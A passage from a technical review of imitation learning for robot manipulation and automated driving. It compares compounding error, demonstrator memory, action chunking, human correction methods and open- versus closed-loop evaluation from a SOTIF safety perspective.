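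These results support the conclusion that memory matters more than compounding error in determining the best horizon, but they don't show that drift causes few failures. The corrections mostly fixed missed insertions and failed screwing, the kinds of failure that drift produces. They did not remove the hovering, probably because they came from the same expert, with the same hidden pauses. A team could therefore see the success rate rise after each round of corrections and still have an arm that sometimes freezes above the cup.

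More history removed much of the need for long horizons. In the table-leg task, policies that received 16 or 20 past images instead of two did best with a horizon of one or two steps. With 1,000 demonstrations from the expert with memory, the best policy with a long history succeeded in 93.2% of runs and the best one with two images in 90.6%. The difference is small, but the policy with the long history also reacts to every change, as it would need to if a cup began to slip. The test runs used the best of five saved versions of each policy, and the error bars don't cover differences between training runs.

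### Why chunks help, and the disagreement over Tool Hang

The usual argument for action chunks is that the policy makes fewer decisions. Lazzati and colleagues tested this argument with delayed policies, which decide at every step but base each decision on an old image, for example one from ten steps earlier. On 90 LIBERO tasks, policies that acted on the current image succeeded in 68.9% of runs, those with chunks in 89.2%, and those with a delay in 94.0%. Fewer decisions therefore cannot be the reason for the improvement on these tasks.

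Memory is again part of the reason. The demonstrators' actions were easiest to predict from an image about ten steps old. In a drawer task, the demonstrator paused briefly after reaching the handle. The policy without a delay predicted the recorded actions about as well as the delayed policy, except around that pause. When the policy without a delay ran the task, it departed from the demonstrator's behaviour at the pause and reached unfamiliar states. Missing memory can therefore cause the first error, which can then compound.

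Memory does not fully explain why chunks help. Lazzati and colleagues estimated for each task how much an old image improved the prediction of the demonstrator's actions. That improvement was only weakly related to how much chunks improved success. They conclude that a delay also limits compounding error, as their bound for delayed policies predicts.

Neither explanation was enough on the harder robomimic tasks, especially Tool Hang, the tool-hanging task mentioned above. These are success rates there in per cent:

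| How the policy acts | Success |
|---|---|
| On the current image, one action at a time | 28.0 |
| On an image with a fixed delay | 51.6 |
| In chunks | 75.2 |
| On an image with a delay drawn at random for each step | 71.8 |
| On the average of several predictions from images of different ages | 42.2 |

A fixed delay brought half the gain of chunks, and random delays brought almost all of it. Lazzati and colleagues conjecture that a policy trained on chunks contains many predictors, one for each delay, and that using a mixture of them cancels some of their individual mistakes. The last row gives a reason for caution about this explanation. Across the robomimic tasks, averaging gave more accurate predictions of held-out actions than chunks did, yet it succeeded far less often on Tool Hang, so held-out error was again a misleading guide to closed-loop success.

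Zhang and colleagues found that chunks helped on the Tool Hang task even when the expert had no memory, which points to compounding error as the reason. But Zeng and colleagues found no such benefit on their own four tasks when the expert had no memory and data were plentiful. They offer two possible explanations for the conflict.

The small training set may have inflated compounding error. With 100 demonstrations of the table-leg task, a memoryless expert also led to a preference for chunks, which supports this explanation.

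The second is that the expert in the Tool Hang experiment succeeded in only about 70% of runs. Zeng and colleagues argue that removing the failed runs could make the remaining demonstrations look as if they came from an expert with memory. This argument seems weaker, because the expert always took the same action in the same state, so removing runs changes which states the data contain but not the action taken in each one. However, it would remove states that tend to lead to failure and so leave the policy with fewer examples of difficult states, which would also increase compounding error.

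The two results are therefore compatible. Compounding error probably shapes the best horizon when data are scarce or the task needs great precision, and memory dominates when there are more demonstrations and they come from people. This fits Goyal's measurements on four robomimic tasks, where Tool Hang had the highest median growth rate for errors at demonstration states. But the same data count against part of Zhang and colleagues' explanation. Their theorem assumes that deviations fade while a chunk runs, and only 1.4% of the demonstration states in Tool Hang were clearly stable. Zeng and colleagues did not run Tool Hang, and settling the matter would require running it with a reliable memoryless expert and varying the number of demonstrations.

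For a team with a real arm, the number of demonstrations is often the deciding factor. Cowling tested policies trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations, all given by people. That is around or below the number at which compounding error still affected the best horizon in the table-leg task. Such a team can therefore expect both compounding error and the problem caused by human demonstrators.

### Telling the two causes apart

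If an arm misses a socket, pushes the table top away and then aims at the table top's old position, it has probably drifted into an unfamiliar state. If it hovers, waits or repeats the same approach, the policy more likely lacks information about what the arm has already done. Cowling's arm that never left its rest pose is probably an example of this second problem, since its policy had no way to track how long the arm had been idle.

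The distinction matters for safety because the images in the second case are familiar. The gripper above the cup appears in every demonstration, so a detector of unfamiliar states would have nothing to flag. Recovery demonstrations do not help much either. Giving the policy more history helps, as does a longer execution horizon, though the longer horizon slows the robot's reactions.

Engineers can diagnose a failure by finding the first bad moment and checking whether the demonstrations contain similar images. If they do, engineers can check whether the demonstrators acted differently there, such as waiting in one run and moving in another, and then restart from that moment with a policy that receives more history. If the failure disappears, the original policy's lack of memory was probably the cause. If the demonstrations contain no similar images, engineers should look further back for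 what brought the arm there, which may itself have been a pause of the wrong length.

Both causes are probably present among Li and colleagues' states, because the annotators chose the states by where a run went wrong, not why. The low recovery rates show that policies lack a response in those states, but not that each state was unfamiliar to the policy that reached it.

### What a simulator leaves out

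Contact is hard to simulate, and results can depend on the simulator. Zeng and colleagues ran the block-pushing task in two simulators. In one, a longer history made the most reactive policies the best or nearly the best. In the other, policies with short horizons also improved relative to the others, but success fell substantially as the history grew, possibly because the plain images made different situations look alike. A hazard analysis would therefore have judged the longer history differently depending on which simulator it used. On two real two-armed tasks, policies with short horizons did better with eight past images than with two, which supports the main finding, though each setting had only 20 trials.

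Simulators also pause while the policy computes, whereas a real arm keeps moving or has to stop. They cannot show how often a bad state will occur in use, because that depends on worn gripper pads, wet cups and the people who place the cups. Li and colleagues' figures give the chance of recovery from a bad state, so an analyst still needs the rate at which that state occurs.

The most important limitation for SOTIF is that all these experiments score only whether the robot finished its task. The simulations include no people near the arm, and a run in which the arm swings towards the edge of the table and then completes the task counts as a success. Li and colleagues also excluded erratic movements and irreversible damage before they measured recovery, because no policy could have continued from there. That is sensible for a benchmark of recovery, but a hazard analysis has to start with those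 runs.

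## Robot trials in which people correct the policy

On a real robot, DAgger would require a person to supply a command for every state the learner reaches, which means 400 commands for a 40-second run at ten commands a second. People who train real robots usually let the policy run, take control only when it goes wrong, and train the next policy on their corrections.

Several trials since 2025 report large gains from having people correct the policy, some from only five to twenty corrected runs. Fewer tested whether the same amount of ordinary demonstration data would have helped as much.

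### From labels to takeovers

The best-known version is human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger). A person supervises the robot and takes over when it reaches an undesirable state (Hu, Wu and colleagues, *RaC*, 2025). The person's commands move the arm, so the person can see their effect and adjust.

Operator takeovers label fewer states than DAgger does. If the operator takes control once the cup visibly leans, the recording shows what to do with a leaning cup but has no label for the crooked grasp a second earlier, which nobody had noticed. The policy may learn to repair the error without learning to avoid it. DAgger's guarantee also no longer applies directly, because the operator labels only some of the states the policy reaches.

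In robot-gated methods, the robot asks for help when some signal crosses a threshold. *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the signals that researchers have tried: uncertainty, novelty, risk, and a predicted gap between the policy's action and the expert's. ThriftyDAgger, for example, uses novelty and risk, and works within a set limit on the person's help. Nobody has to watch one robot all the time, but the robot asks only about trouble it can detect. An arm that hovers above a cup because it lacks memory would probably not ask.

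### One round of collection

RaC is a set of rules for what the person does after taking over. Hu and colleagues used it on a robot with two arms and three cameras. In one task, the robot takes a hanger off a rack, works it into both sides of a shirt's collar and hangs the shirt up. Before the first round, people record ordinary demonstrations and train a first policy on them. A round then goes as follows:

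1. Reset the scene and start the current policy. It predicts one second of movement, carries out half of it, and takes in new images.
2. Watch the run with a virtual-reality controller in hand. If the robot finishes without help, keep the whole run as training data. It doesn't count towards the round's budget of human effort.
3. If failure looks imminent, hold down a button on the controller. The arm now follows the hand.
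4. Steer the robot back to a familiar position. A heatmap laid over the overhead camera's picture shows where the grippers usually were in the first demonstrations.
5. From there, complete the current sub-task, for example by pushing the hanger into the collar.
6. Release the button and end the run, even if later sub-tasks remain.
7. Store the person's part of the run and discard the policy's part.
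8. When the budget is used up, add the new recordings to all the earlier ones and train the next policy.

Hu and colleagues' first rule is to return the robot to a familiar position before correcting it, and their second is to end the run after the intervention. By their definitions, if a person takes over at step $t$, a recovery segment ends in a state that the demonstrations visited up to step $t$, and a corrective segment ends in a state that the demonstrations visited later.

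Operators seldom return the robot to a familiar state unless told to. In a simulated assembly task, operators who followed the first rule recorded between one and two frames of correction for every frame of recovery. Without the rule, the ratio was three to one in some rounds and ten to one in others. Recoveries were also rarer than corrections in a 1% sample of DROID, a large public collection of robot demonstrations, where Hu and colleagues found recoveries in 3.68% of episodes and corrections in 16.58%.

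The second rule is to end the run early, because a person's correction changes the state in which later sub-tasks begin. If a person has just seated the hanger neatly, the policy would hang up the shirt from a state that it would not have reached alone. Data collected from there may do little to help it in the states that it does reach alone. In the simulated task, ending the run early improved the policy more for the same amount of data than letting it continue, even when operators did not follow the first rule.

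Retreating makes sense when a task can start from many positions but must end in one of a few. The shirt can lie almost anywhere under the hanger, but the hanger has to enter the collar precisely. Retreating is therefore easier to learn than inserting the hanger, and a policy that can retreat can try again. If each try succeeds half the time and tries are independent, at least one of three tries succeeds in 87.5% of runs.

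Repeated tries at a task are probably not independent. A policy that misjudges a shirt's collar on one try may misjudge it on the next, and Li and colleagues found that policies seldom succeeded from bad states they had caused themselves. Hu and colleagues report that success rose across training rounds along with the average number of recoveries in successful runs. But later rounds also had more data of every kind, so this correlation doesn't show that the retries caused the gain.

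### How much weight a correction gets

Corrections make up a small part of the data, so ordinary training may give them little influence. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DexHiL*, compensate by weighting each sample. If category $c$ makes up a share $P(c)$ of the data and should make up a share $P^*(c)$ of the training, each of its samples gets the weight

$$w(c) = \frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)}$$

They weight the recorded samples so that interventions make up half of the total weight. If interventions are 5% of the recordings, each intervention sample counts ten times and every other sample about 0.53 times. This resembles Spencer and colleagues' proposal to give more weight to demonstrations from states that the policy visits, but here the robot finds those states by running the policy.

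Han and colleagues tested a multi-fingered hand on two tasks, pulling out a tissue and grasping a plush toy. After three rounds, they report gains of 20% and 30% over a policy trained on the same amount of ordinary data, and they credit the weighting with most of the improvement. The weighting also applies to poor corrections, so if an operator once rescues a cup by swinging it over the table edge, that movement counts ten times.

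### Results on real robots

On the shirt task, RaC's policy succeeded in 78.3% of 60 trials after training on five hours of data, including the initial demonstrations. Hu and colleagues compare this with an earlier system from another laboratory that reached 75% with 5,345 demonstrations, which they estimate took roughly 89 hours. The 95% interval for RaC runs from about 66% to 87%, so the two success rates are statistically indistinguishable. RaC used far less data, but the robots, operators and policies also differed.

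Hu and colleagues' comparison in their own laboratory, on the same robot, is more informative. They needed at least twice as much data to reach a given success rate with ordinary demonstrations as with RaC, and HG-DAgger performed between the two. They tested ordinary demonstrations at scale on only one of their three real tasks, because collecting so many was too expensive.

In *FlowDAgger*, Murray, Chen and colleagues (2026) leave a large pretrained policy unchanged. The policy turns random noise into an action chunk in several small steps, and for a given image, the noise alone determines the action. When a person corrects the robot, they run these steps backwards to find the noise that would have produced the person's action. A small second network then learns to choose such noise. Half of each training batch comes from corrections and half from the policy's own successful runs.

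Murray and colleagues tested eight tasks on real robot arms, with 30 trials for each success rate. On toolbox packing, FlowDAgger raised success from 13% to 80% after ten correction episodes. Ordinary fine-tuning, which retrains the whole policy on extra demonstrations, reached 63%, but the gap is five runs and could be chance. FlowDAgger did better than fine-tuning on six of the eight tasks, equalled it on one and did slightly worse on one, which is stronger evidence than the toolbox result alone.

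Recova uses a separate policy for recovery. An AI model that reads images monitors the task policy through four cameras. When something goes wrong, such as a ring catching on the tip of a peg, the model sends the recovery policy an instruction such as "push the stuck ring down", then checks whether the task can continue. If no learned recovery works, a person demonstrates one, and the recording is added to the training data for whichever policy needs it. Liu and colleagues ran four tasks on two-armed robots: packing a pencil box, stacking rings, drawing a mahjong tile, and discarding one.

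The table gives success rates in per cent. The ordinary data in the first row come from the other laboratory's system.

| Trial | Trials per task | Before corrections | Ordinary data | With corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, shirt | 60 | – | 75.0 | 78.3 |
| Murray and colleagues, toolbox | 30 | 13 | 63 | 80 |
| Murray and colleagues, mean of eight tasks | 30 | 48 | 65 | 77 |
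| Liu and colleagues, mean of four tasks | 20 | 23.8 | – | 77.5 |
| The same, with recovery skills switched on | 20 | 23.8 | – | 87.5 |

The rise in success rate from 23.8% to 77.5% in Liu and colleagues' trial is far too large to be chance, so the whole cycle works on these tasks. The trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from corrections, because the data also include the policy's own successful runs and the paper reports no policy trained on an equal number of extra ordinary demonstrations. The further rise to 87.5%, from 62 to 70 successes in 80 trials, occurred on all four tasks but could still be luck.

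### Corrections against an equal amount of ordinary data

Park, Rasyad and colleagues (2026), in *DreamVLA*, ran the missing comparison in simulation, using a humanoid robot and an automated expert instead of a human one. The expert received the exact positions of all objects, while the policy received only camera images, its own joint readings and an instruction. Park and colleagues trained a first policy on 200 expert runs and let it try the task. They then restored the simulator to a random moment in each failed run and let the expert take over. If the expert finished the task, they kept its part of the run.

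Each of three rounds added 200 such recoveries, bringing the total to 800 recordings. For comparison, another policy was trained on 800 ordinary expert runs. The table shows success rates in per cent, over 100 runs for each policy and task.

| Training data | Picking from a platform | Opening a drawer | Pressing a button | Walking and picking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 expert runs | 0 | 51 | 59 | 0 |
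| 800 expert runs | 0 | 54 | 57 | 0 |
| 200 expert runs and 600 recoveries | 54 | 60 | 69 | 18 |
| The expert itself | 88.6 | 74.0 | 81.0 | 76.0 |

On the picking task, four times as many clean runs made no difference, while the recoveries raised success from 0% to 54%. This is strong evidence that the content of the data mattered, because the clean runs probably contained more recorded time. Each recovery starts only partway through a task. On the drawer and button tasks, the gains over the control were 6 and 12 points, which could be due to chance. Drift probably matters most in tasks where a small misalignment makes the robot lose the object.

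On a real robot, a person would have to take over during the run. Park and colleagues discarded every recovery that the expert failed to complete, so the policy gets no guidance in the states that are hardest to escape. These states may matter most for safety.

FlowDAgger's simulation tests include a less favourable result, in which corrections were no better than ordinary demonstrations with two of three training methods. Murray and colleagues compared several methods on twelve tasks, each with 50 additional runs. The unmodified policy succeeded in 53% of trials on average, and ordinary fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations reached 71%. Three methods learned from the same kind of human-gated corrections. FlowDAgger reached 78%, a method that adjusted a small part of the policy's weights reached 68%, and one that added a learned offset to the policy's actions reached 64%.

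The strongest contrary evidence comes from the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, the successor to the 2025 contest whose winner could not reopen its gripper. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) used a single policy for 100 simulated tasks, with 200 demonstrations of each. They tried two kinds of recovery data, both starting from saved states of the policy's failed runs.

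- **Scripted recoveries.** Coding agents wrote short programs for selected failures. In the task of turning on a radio, success rose from about 50% to between 60% and 75%. In a picture-hanging task, the recoveries fixed the failure they targeted, but the robot still did not complete the task.
- **Human recoveries.** People steered the robot out of failed states in a coffee-station task. One policy then trained further on the 200 task demonstrations alone, while another drew 5% of its samples from 70 recovery segments. The score is the fraction of the task's goal conditions that the robot meets. It was 0.367 with the recoveries and 0.267 without them, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.131).

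Larchenko and colleagues then dropped the approach. They lacked the time and computing power to collect recoveries for all 100 tasks, and they saw the base policy close most of the gap by itself as its main training run went on. They concluded that recovery data probably help undertrained policies most, but this is based on an observation from a contest, without a controlled comparison.

The result fits Park and colleagues' control if the two policies were at different stages. The BEHAVIOR policy had been trained for only about one pass through its 1,950 hours of demonstrations, so it could still learn from them. Training on 100 tasks may also have helped it to recover, as training on 50 seemed to in 2025. In the humanoid picking task, by contrast, 600 more clean runs brought no improvement. Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training,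 and Evaluation* that longer training and larger batches also improved performance on real robots. They still expect complex skills to need further rounds such as DAgger fine-tuning. In their comparison of six designs, each trained on 7,000 hours of data, the best turned every mug upright in only 2% of trials. These results suggest training the base policy until it stops improving, then collecting corrections for the failures that remain.

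A recovery helps only if the policy can do the next step. Larchenko and colleagues also let GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI, take control for short recoveries. All eight test runs on two tasks that involve attaching parts still scored zero. After each recovery, control returned to a policy that could not make the precise attachment.

### Whether the mistakes have to be the policy's own

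Letting a policy fail on a real robot is slow and sometimes dangerous. Hu and colleagues rejected the easier method of putting the arm into a bad state on purpose and recording the way out. They argue that a policy's mistakes depend closely on the policy, so invented mistakes may not match them, and they think collecting such data without running the policy is unlikely to work. Zhang and colleagues' theorem appears to contradict them. It shows that, under its assumptions, demonstrations with added noise can limit drift without anyone running the policy.

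Li and colleagues' simulations support the first part of Hu and colleagues' argument, because other policies recovered from a policy's bad states far more often than that policy did itself. But they don't show that staged data would fail. Training data have to cover the states that the policy reaches, but don't have to contain them equally often, and Spencer and colleagues' bound doesn't depend on why a cup leaned in the demonstrations. The danger is in mistakes that nobody thought to stage, because the bound returns to its worst case for them.

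Adding noise removes the need to think of mistakes, but it produces mostly small ones. A few millimetres of disturbance will make a hanger approach the collar at a slightly different angle, but will seldom make a skilled operator miss the collar completely, which is the sort of error from which RaC's operators retreat. The theorem also requires smooth dynamics, which contact does not provide. Both positions may therefore be right, with noise suited to small deviations while the arm moves freely or carries a firmly held object, and takeovers suited to missed grasps and failed insertions.

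No trial has tested this directly. Hu and colleagues compared RaC with ordinary demonstrations and with HG-DAgger, but not with staged failures or noise. DART's success with human supervisors shows that noise can help on a real arm, but in those tests Laskey and colleagues compared it with behaviour cloning, not with takeovers. Zeng and colleagues tried both corrections and noise on one simulated task, but their aim was to find the best execution horizon.

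A fair test would train four copies of one policy on equal amounts of human-operated data, with a different type for each copy: ordinary demonstrations, noisy demonstrations, staged failures and takeovers. If the true success rates of two methods were 65% and 77%, as in FlowDAgger's average results, a team would need about 220 trials of each method for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experiments above used 20 to 60 trials per task.

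### What a success rate leaves out

All these trials mainly report whether the robot completed its task. In Hu and colleagues' simulated assembly task, one policy trained on ordinary demonstrations pressed with excessive force until the part went in, and the run counted as a success. Several methods also train on the policy's own successful runs. If a robot arm swings close to someone's hand but still delivers a cup, that run can become training data for the next policy.

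Retrying can increase harm along with success. In an invented example, each attempt to place a cup succeeds 50% of the time, fails harmlessly 40% of the time and drops the cup 10% of the time. A robot that retreats and tries again after every harmless failure will eventually either succeed or drop the cup. It succeeds in $0.5/0.6$, or 83%, of runs and drops the cup in 17%, compared with 50% and 10% for a robot that makes only one attempt. The retries are worthwhile only if the team also makes each attempt safer or limits the number of attempts.

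Small samples also make claims about people's involvement uncertain. When the task was drawing a mahjong tile, Liu and colleagues' operators took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. With only seven episodes, the true takeover rate in the fourth round could be up to 35%, at 95% confidence. In a later session on four robots at once, the task policy completed 22 of 31 episodes, and people controlled the robots for 11% of the time. The problem is even clearer in Larchenko and colleagues' results. On one task, two runs with a monitor that could call for help averaged a score of 0.67, compared with 0.17 for the policy alone, but the helper never acted in one of those two runs.

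Each round of corrections also changes the policy, which changes the states the robot reaches. Larchenko and colleagues kept notes on where their policy failed so that the monitor would know what to look for. They had to cut the notes back as training went on because the early failures had stopped occurring.

Correcting a policy on one task can cause new failures on others. After Murray and colleagues adapted a policy to a hammering task in simulation, they tested it on five other tasks, on which the original policy had averaged 96% success. With ordinary fine-tuning, the average fell to 2%. With FlowDAgger it fell only to 88%, but success on one of the five, a pushing task, dropped from 96% to 56%. A team that had measured the hazards of pushing before correcting the hammering would have to measure them again.

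Allshire and colleagues warn that a policy's error on held-out demonstrations cannot reliably predict its success rate or reveal how it fails, so a team still has to run each new policy. They did find more reason to trust such checks than Cowling did. Across their models, lower error in the predicted actions went with better performance on real robots. Their models learned from thousands of hours of data and Cowling's from far less, which may explain the difference.

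## Evidence from automated driving

ISO 21448 applies directly to cars, and researchers in automated driving encountered drift early. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau built ALVINN, a small neural network that learned to steer a vehicle along a road from camera images. A good driver keeps to the middle of the lane, so recordings of good driving contain no examples of steering back from the edge. Pomerleau shifted and rotated the recorded images by computer to make the vehicle appear off-centre, and paired each altered image with a steering command that would return the vehicle to the middle.

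NVIDIA's engineers used the same idea in 2016 for a much larger network that steered a real car. They added cameras on the left and right of the car, which show the road roughly as the centre camera would if the car had strayed. Training on these views with corrected steering commands taught the network to return to the lane, without anyone having to let the car drift to collect the images. The views cover errors of position and heading in the lane, but not errors such as reaching a junction too fast or braking too late for the vehicle ahead.

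### Why scores on recorded drives mislead

Open-loop evaluation is misleading for cars, as it was for the cup policy, because the recording continues along the human's path whatever the policy outputs. If a policy pointed the car one degree too far left at 15 m/s, the car would be a metre off course after four seconds, but the score would include only the one-degree error.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten et al., 2023) measures the effect with nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. The simulator can score a planner against the recording or let the planner control the car for 15 seconds. When the planner is in control, the other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or react according to a simple car-following formula. Scores run from 0 to 100.

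| Planner | Open-loop score | In control, replayed traffic | In control, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules for following a lane | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| Small learned network | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Rules that simulate 15 candidate plans and pick one | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| Exact replay of the human's path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

The learned network predicted the human's path far better than either rule-based planner but drove much worse. In one scene, it started in the lane the human had chosen. After half a second it began to extrapolate its own errors, and it then left the road.

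Drift explains only part of the difference. In the same scene, the fixed rules put the car in a different lane from the human's and kept it safely on the road, but the open-loop score counted this as a large error. A second comparison gives more direct evidence of feedback. When the network also received the car's movements over the past two seconds, its open-loop score rose from 69 to 72, but its score when controlling the car in replayed traffic fell from 50 to 34. This fits Spencer and colleagues' warning about policies that receive their own past actions as input.

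### How weakly the scores track driving

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models to steer in CARLA, a driving simulator, and compared each model's steering error on recordings with its success in reaching a destination. Among the better half of the models, the correlation between the two in an unfamiliar town had a magnitude of only 0.39. Of two models with similar steering errors, one crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong moment, and the other completed most of its trials.

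Changing the recordings raised the correlation more than changing the formula did. The correlation rose to 0.54 when the expert's recorded drives included random disturbances and the recoveries from them, and to 0.77 when they also included views from side cameras. The best alternative formula, which only checks whether the policy steers left, right or straight on as the expert did, reached 0.65 on ordinary recordings. Shifted views are therefore useful for testing as well as training, because they show how a policy responds off course.

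These correlations may not hold in harder traffic. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison with 82 models on longer routes, using a driving score that also counts collisions and traffic violations. The correlation for the left-right-straight formula fell to 0.22. Their own metric gives more weight to errors at moments when the model's predictions vary as random parts of the network are switched off. Its correlation was 0.69, which means it accounts for roughly half of the variation in driving scores. They tuned the metric's weights, so 0.69 may be somewhat optimistic for new models.

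Newer open-loop scores simulate a few seconds of the planned path and check it for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for planners tested in both open and closed loop. For seven planners, distance from the human's path hardly predicted the driving score on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes with staged hazards. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, but the values in its table give about −0.14. For eight planners, one of the newer scores, from the NAVSIM benchmark, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score.

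That result is encouraging, but the sample is very small and a good driving score does not mean low risk. The collision part of the NAVSIM score correlated at only 0.45, compared with 0.83 for the progress part. A safety analyst might still prefer the planner with the best collision results, although it came third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive, where slow driving lowers the score.

*iPad* (2025) reports that, across 20 saved versions of one planner, better collision scores on recordings went with worse closed-loop driving. The suggested reason is that the recorded vehicles could not react to the planner's car. By contrast, Wang and colleagues cite work by Waymo, the robotaxi company, in which, as data and computing power grew, open-loop error and closed-loop failures followed the same kind of curve, as long as the design stayed the same. Cowling saw a similar pattern within one type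 of robot arm policy.

### What behaviour cloning could not learn from more driving

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) considered drift largely manageable in practice with added noise or extra cameras, and looked for other limits of behavior cloning. They trained a network on an automated expert's driving in one CARLA town and ended each test run at the first serious collision. The table gives success rates in per cent.

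| Traffic | Training conditions | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 90 |
| Moderate | 83 | 56 |
| Dense | 42 | 24 |

Training on ten hours of driving gave better results on most tasks than training on 100 hours. The extra hours came from the same town and contained little new. They also made what Codevilla and colleagues call the inertia problem more common. A stopped car in the recordings is almost always still stopped a moment later, so the network learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, and the car sometimes never set off again. Training the same network from different random starting values could also change success by as much as 42% when there was other traffic.

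The later Waymo result suggests that more data help when they add variety, so the finding about ten hours probably reflects the one simulated town more than behaviour cloning in general. Inertia has been a more persistent problem. Zhong and colleagues, whose 2026 experiment comes next, still needed a special rule to catch cars that had stopped for no reason, and 21.6% of their correction data came from restarting them.

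### RoG-DAgger

*RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) studied SimLingo, a driving model that uses one front camera and learned from an automated expert. The study examined 68 of SimLingo's failed routes on Bench2Drive and found collisions in 53. It also found that SimLingo, when driving, reached much lower times-to-collision (the seconds left before two vehicles would collide if neither changed speed or direction) than its training data contained.

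Some of this gap may come from the routes, which stage dangerous situations on purpose. But the automated expert completed 92% of the same routes without any violation, so most of the danger was avoidable. However, the expert knows the exact position of every vehicle, which a camera cannot provide, so its success does not show how much drift contributed to SimLingo's failures.

DAgger depends on good labels from the expert. Zhong and colleagues checked these labels by simulating the expert's plans for the two seconds before each of SimLingo's crashes. About 30% of the plans still ended in a predicted collision, and the share rose to 43% in the last second. The usual expert mostly brakes along a fixed route, and braking was often too late.

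- **More ways out.** If full braking would not prevent the collision, the expert tries paths shifted sideways in steps of 20 cm, up to 3 m. At junctions it also tries a quarter and half of the current speed. It uses the first plan that avoids every predicted collision and stays within the permitted lane limits.
- **Later takeover.** SimLingo stays in control while braking would still be enough. The expert takes over when only a shifted path works and less than a second remains, or when this happens in two of four consecutive frames with 1 to 1.5 seconds left. If no plan works, it takes over and brakes.
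- **The same view.** The expert ignores vehicles that SimLingo's camera cannot see, since SimLingo could not learn to react to them.

The second rule collects states near the point of no return, but often too late. By Zhong and colleagues' counts, about 38% of the data from these takeovers began where the search found no escape. The search covers few manoeuvres and assumes that other vehicles do not react, so some of those crashes may have been avoidable.

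A separate run lets SimLingo drive uncorrected until it collides or breaks a rule, and keeps the two seconds before and after. The states before the failure are labelled with the new expert's plans. These states matter because a policy trained only on the expert's driving after it took over succeeded on 68.0% of Bench2Drive routes, compared with 73.5% for the full method. When people take over robot arms late, their corrections also leave out the moments before the failure.

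| Test | Measure | SimLingo | RoG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive | Driving score | 85.1 | 90.3 |
| Bench2Drive | Successful routes, % | 67.3 | 73.5 |
| Longest6 v2, long routes | Driving score | 22 | 44 |
| Longest6 v2, long routes | Share of route completed, % | 70 | 88 |
| Fail2Drive, familiar scenes | Successful routes, % | 79.3 | 80.0 |
| Fail2Drive, changed scenes | Successful routes, % | 55.0 | 66.0 |

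The gain on Bench2Drive is modest. The method added about four points to the 86.6 scored by the version of SimLingo that Zhong and colleagues retrained, and Wang and colleagues put the variation between runs of one model at about five. Ordinary DAgger with the usual expert scored 87.9 and raised the share of successful routes only from 66.4% to 66.7%. This suggests that collecting data while the learner drives helps little if the expert's corrections don't work.

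The doubled score on Longest6 v2 is stronger evidence of a real improvement but weaker evidence about compounding errors, because a car with a constant accident rate also scores worse on longer routes. A score of 44 also does not indicate safe driving. Under Bench2Drive's scoring rule, each collision with a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, so a completed route with one such collision still scores 60.

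On Fail2Drive, the retrained car did much better when something blocked the road completely. It did worse in the scenes that test whether a car copes with harmless oddities, where its combined score fell from 86.8 to 80.7, apparently because it had become too cautious near unusual roadworks. The new round of corrections again changed which scenes were difficult.

### What a scenario test can reveal

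SOTIF testing for cars relies heavily on scenarios, many of which come from recorded drives. A test based on a recording can find different problems depending on which parts of the recording are free to change.

| Test | Path of the car under test | Other road users | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop replay | The human's | Recorded | Wrong decisions on the human's path |
| Closed loop, replayed traffic | The policy's | Recorded | Drift relative to the road |
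| Closed loop, reacting traffic | The policy's | Simulated | Drift, including how others respond to it |

Replaying a logged drive through a wet bend tests the policy only on the human driver's line. Passing this test does not show how the policy will handle the next bend if the car arrives there half a metre too far out.

Putting the policy in control exposes that error, but replaying recorded traffic around it creates false errors. If the car drives 2 m/s slower than the human did and a recorded vehicle followed 20 m behind, that vehicle hits the car after ten seconds, although a real driver would have slowed down. Replay can also hide danger, because a recorded driver doesn't react when the car cuts in, while a real one might have to brake or swerve.

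Simulated traffic that reacts to the vehicle is only as realistic as its model of drivers. In Dauner and colleagues' test, an exact replay of the human's path scored 94 among recorded vehicles but 80 among simulated ones, because the human had been responding to drivers who behaved differently. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which introduced nuPlan, notes that nuPlan's simulated drivers follow nearly the same formula as the rule-based planner, which may favour that planner. Logs also contain only the images recorded along the human's path, so a camera-based policy needs newly generated views once it leaves that path. RoG-DAgger depends on CARLA's artificial images for this reason, and Zhong and colleagues name simulators built from real recordings as the next step.

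*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends at least one test on real recordings and one in a reactive simulation. Only the simulation test can provide evidence that a system does not drift, and only for the kinds of road users and images that the simulator reproduces well.

### What carries over to robot arms

Replay has nearly the same problem for household robots as for cars, because a recorded person doesn't react to the robot, just as recorded traffic doesn't react to the car. *Robots That Take Initiative* tested methods for anticipating a user's needs with a simulated person who adapts to the robot. Earlier methods that had done well against a fixed model of the user did far worse, and some caused more work than they saved. The simulated person was a language model, so the size of the effect in a real home is unknown. The check on the expert's corrections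 also applies to household robots, since a correction that comes too late to save the cup is poor training data.

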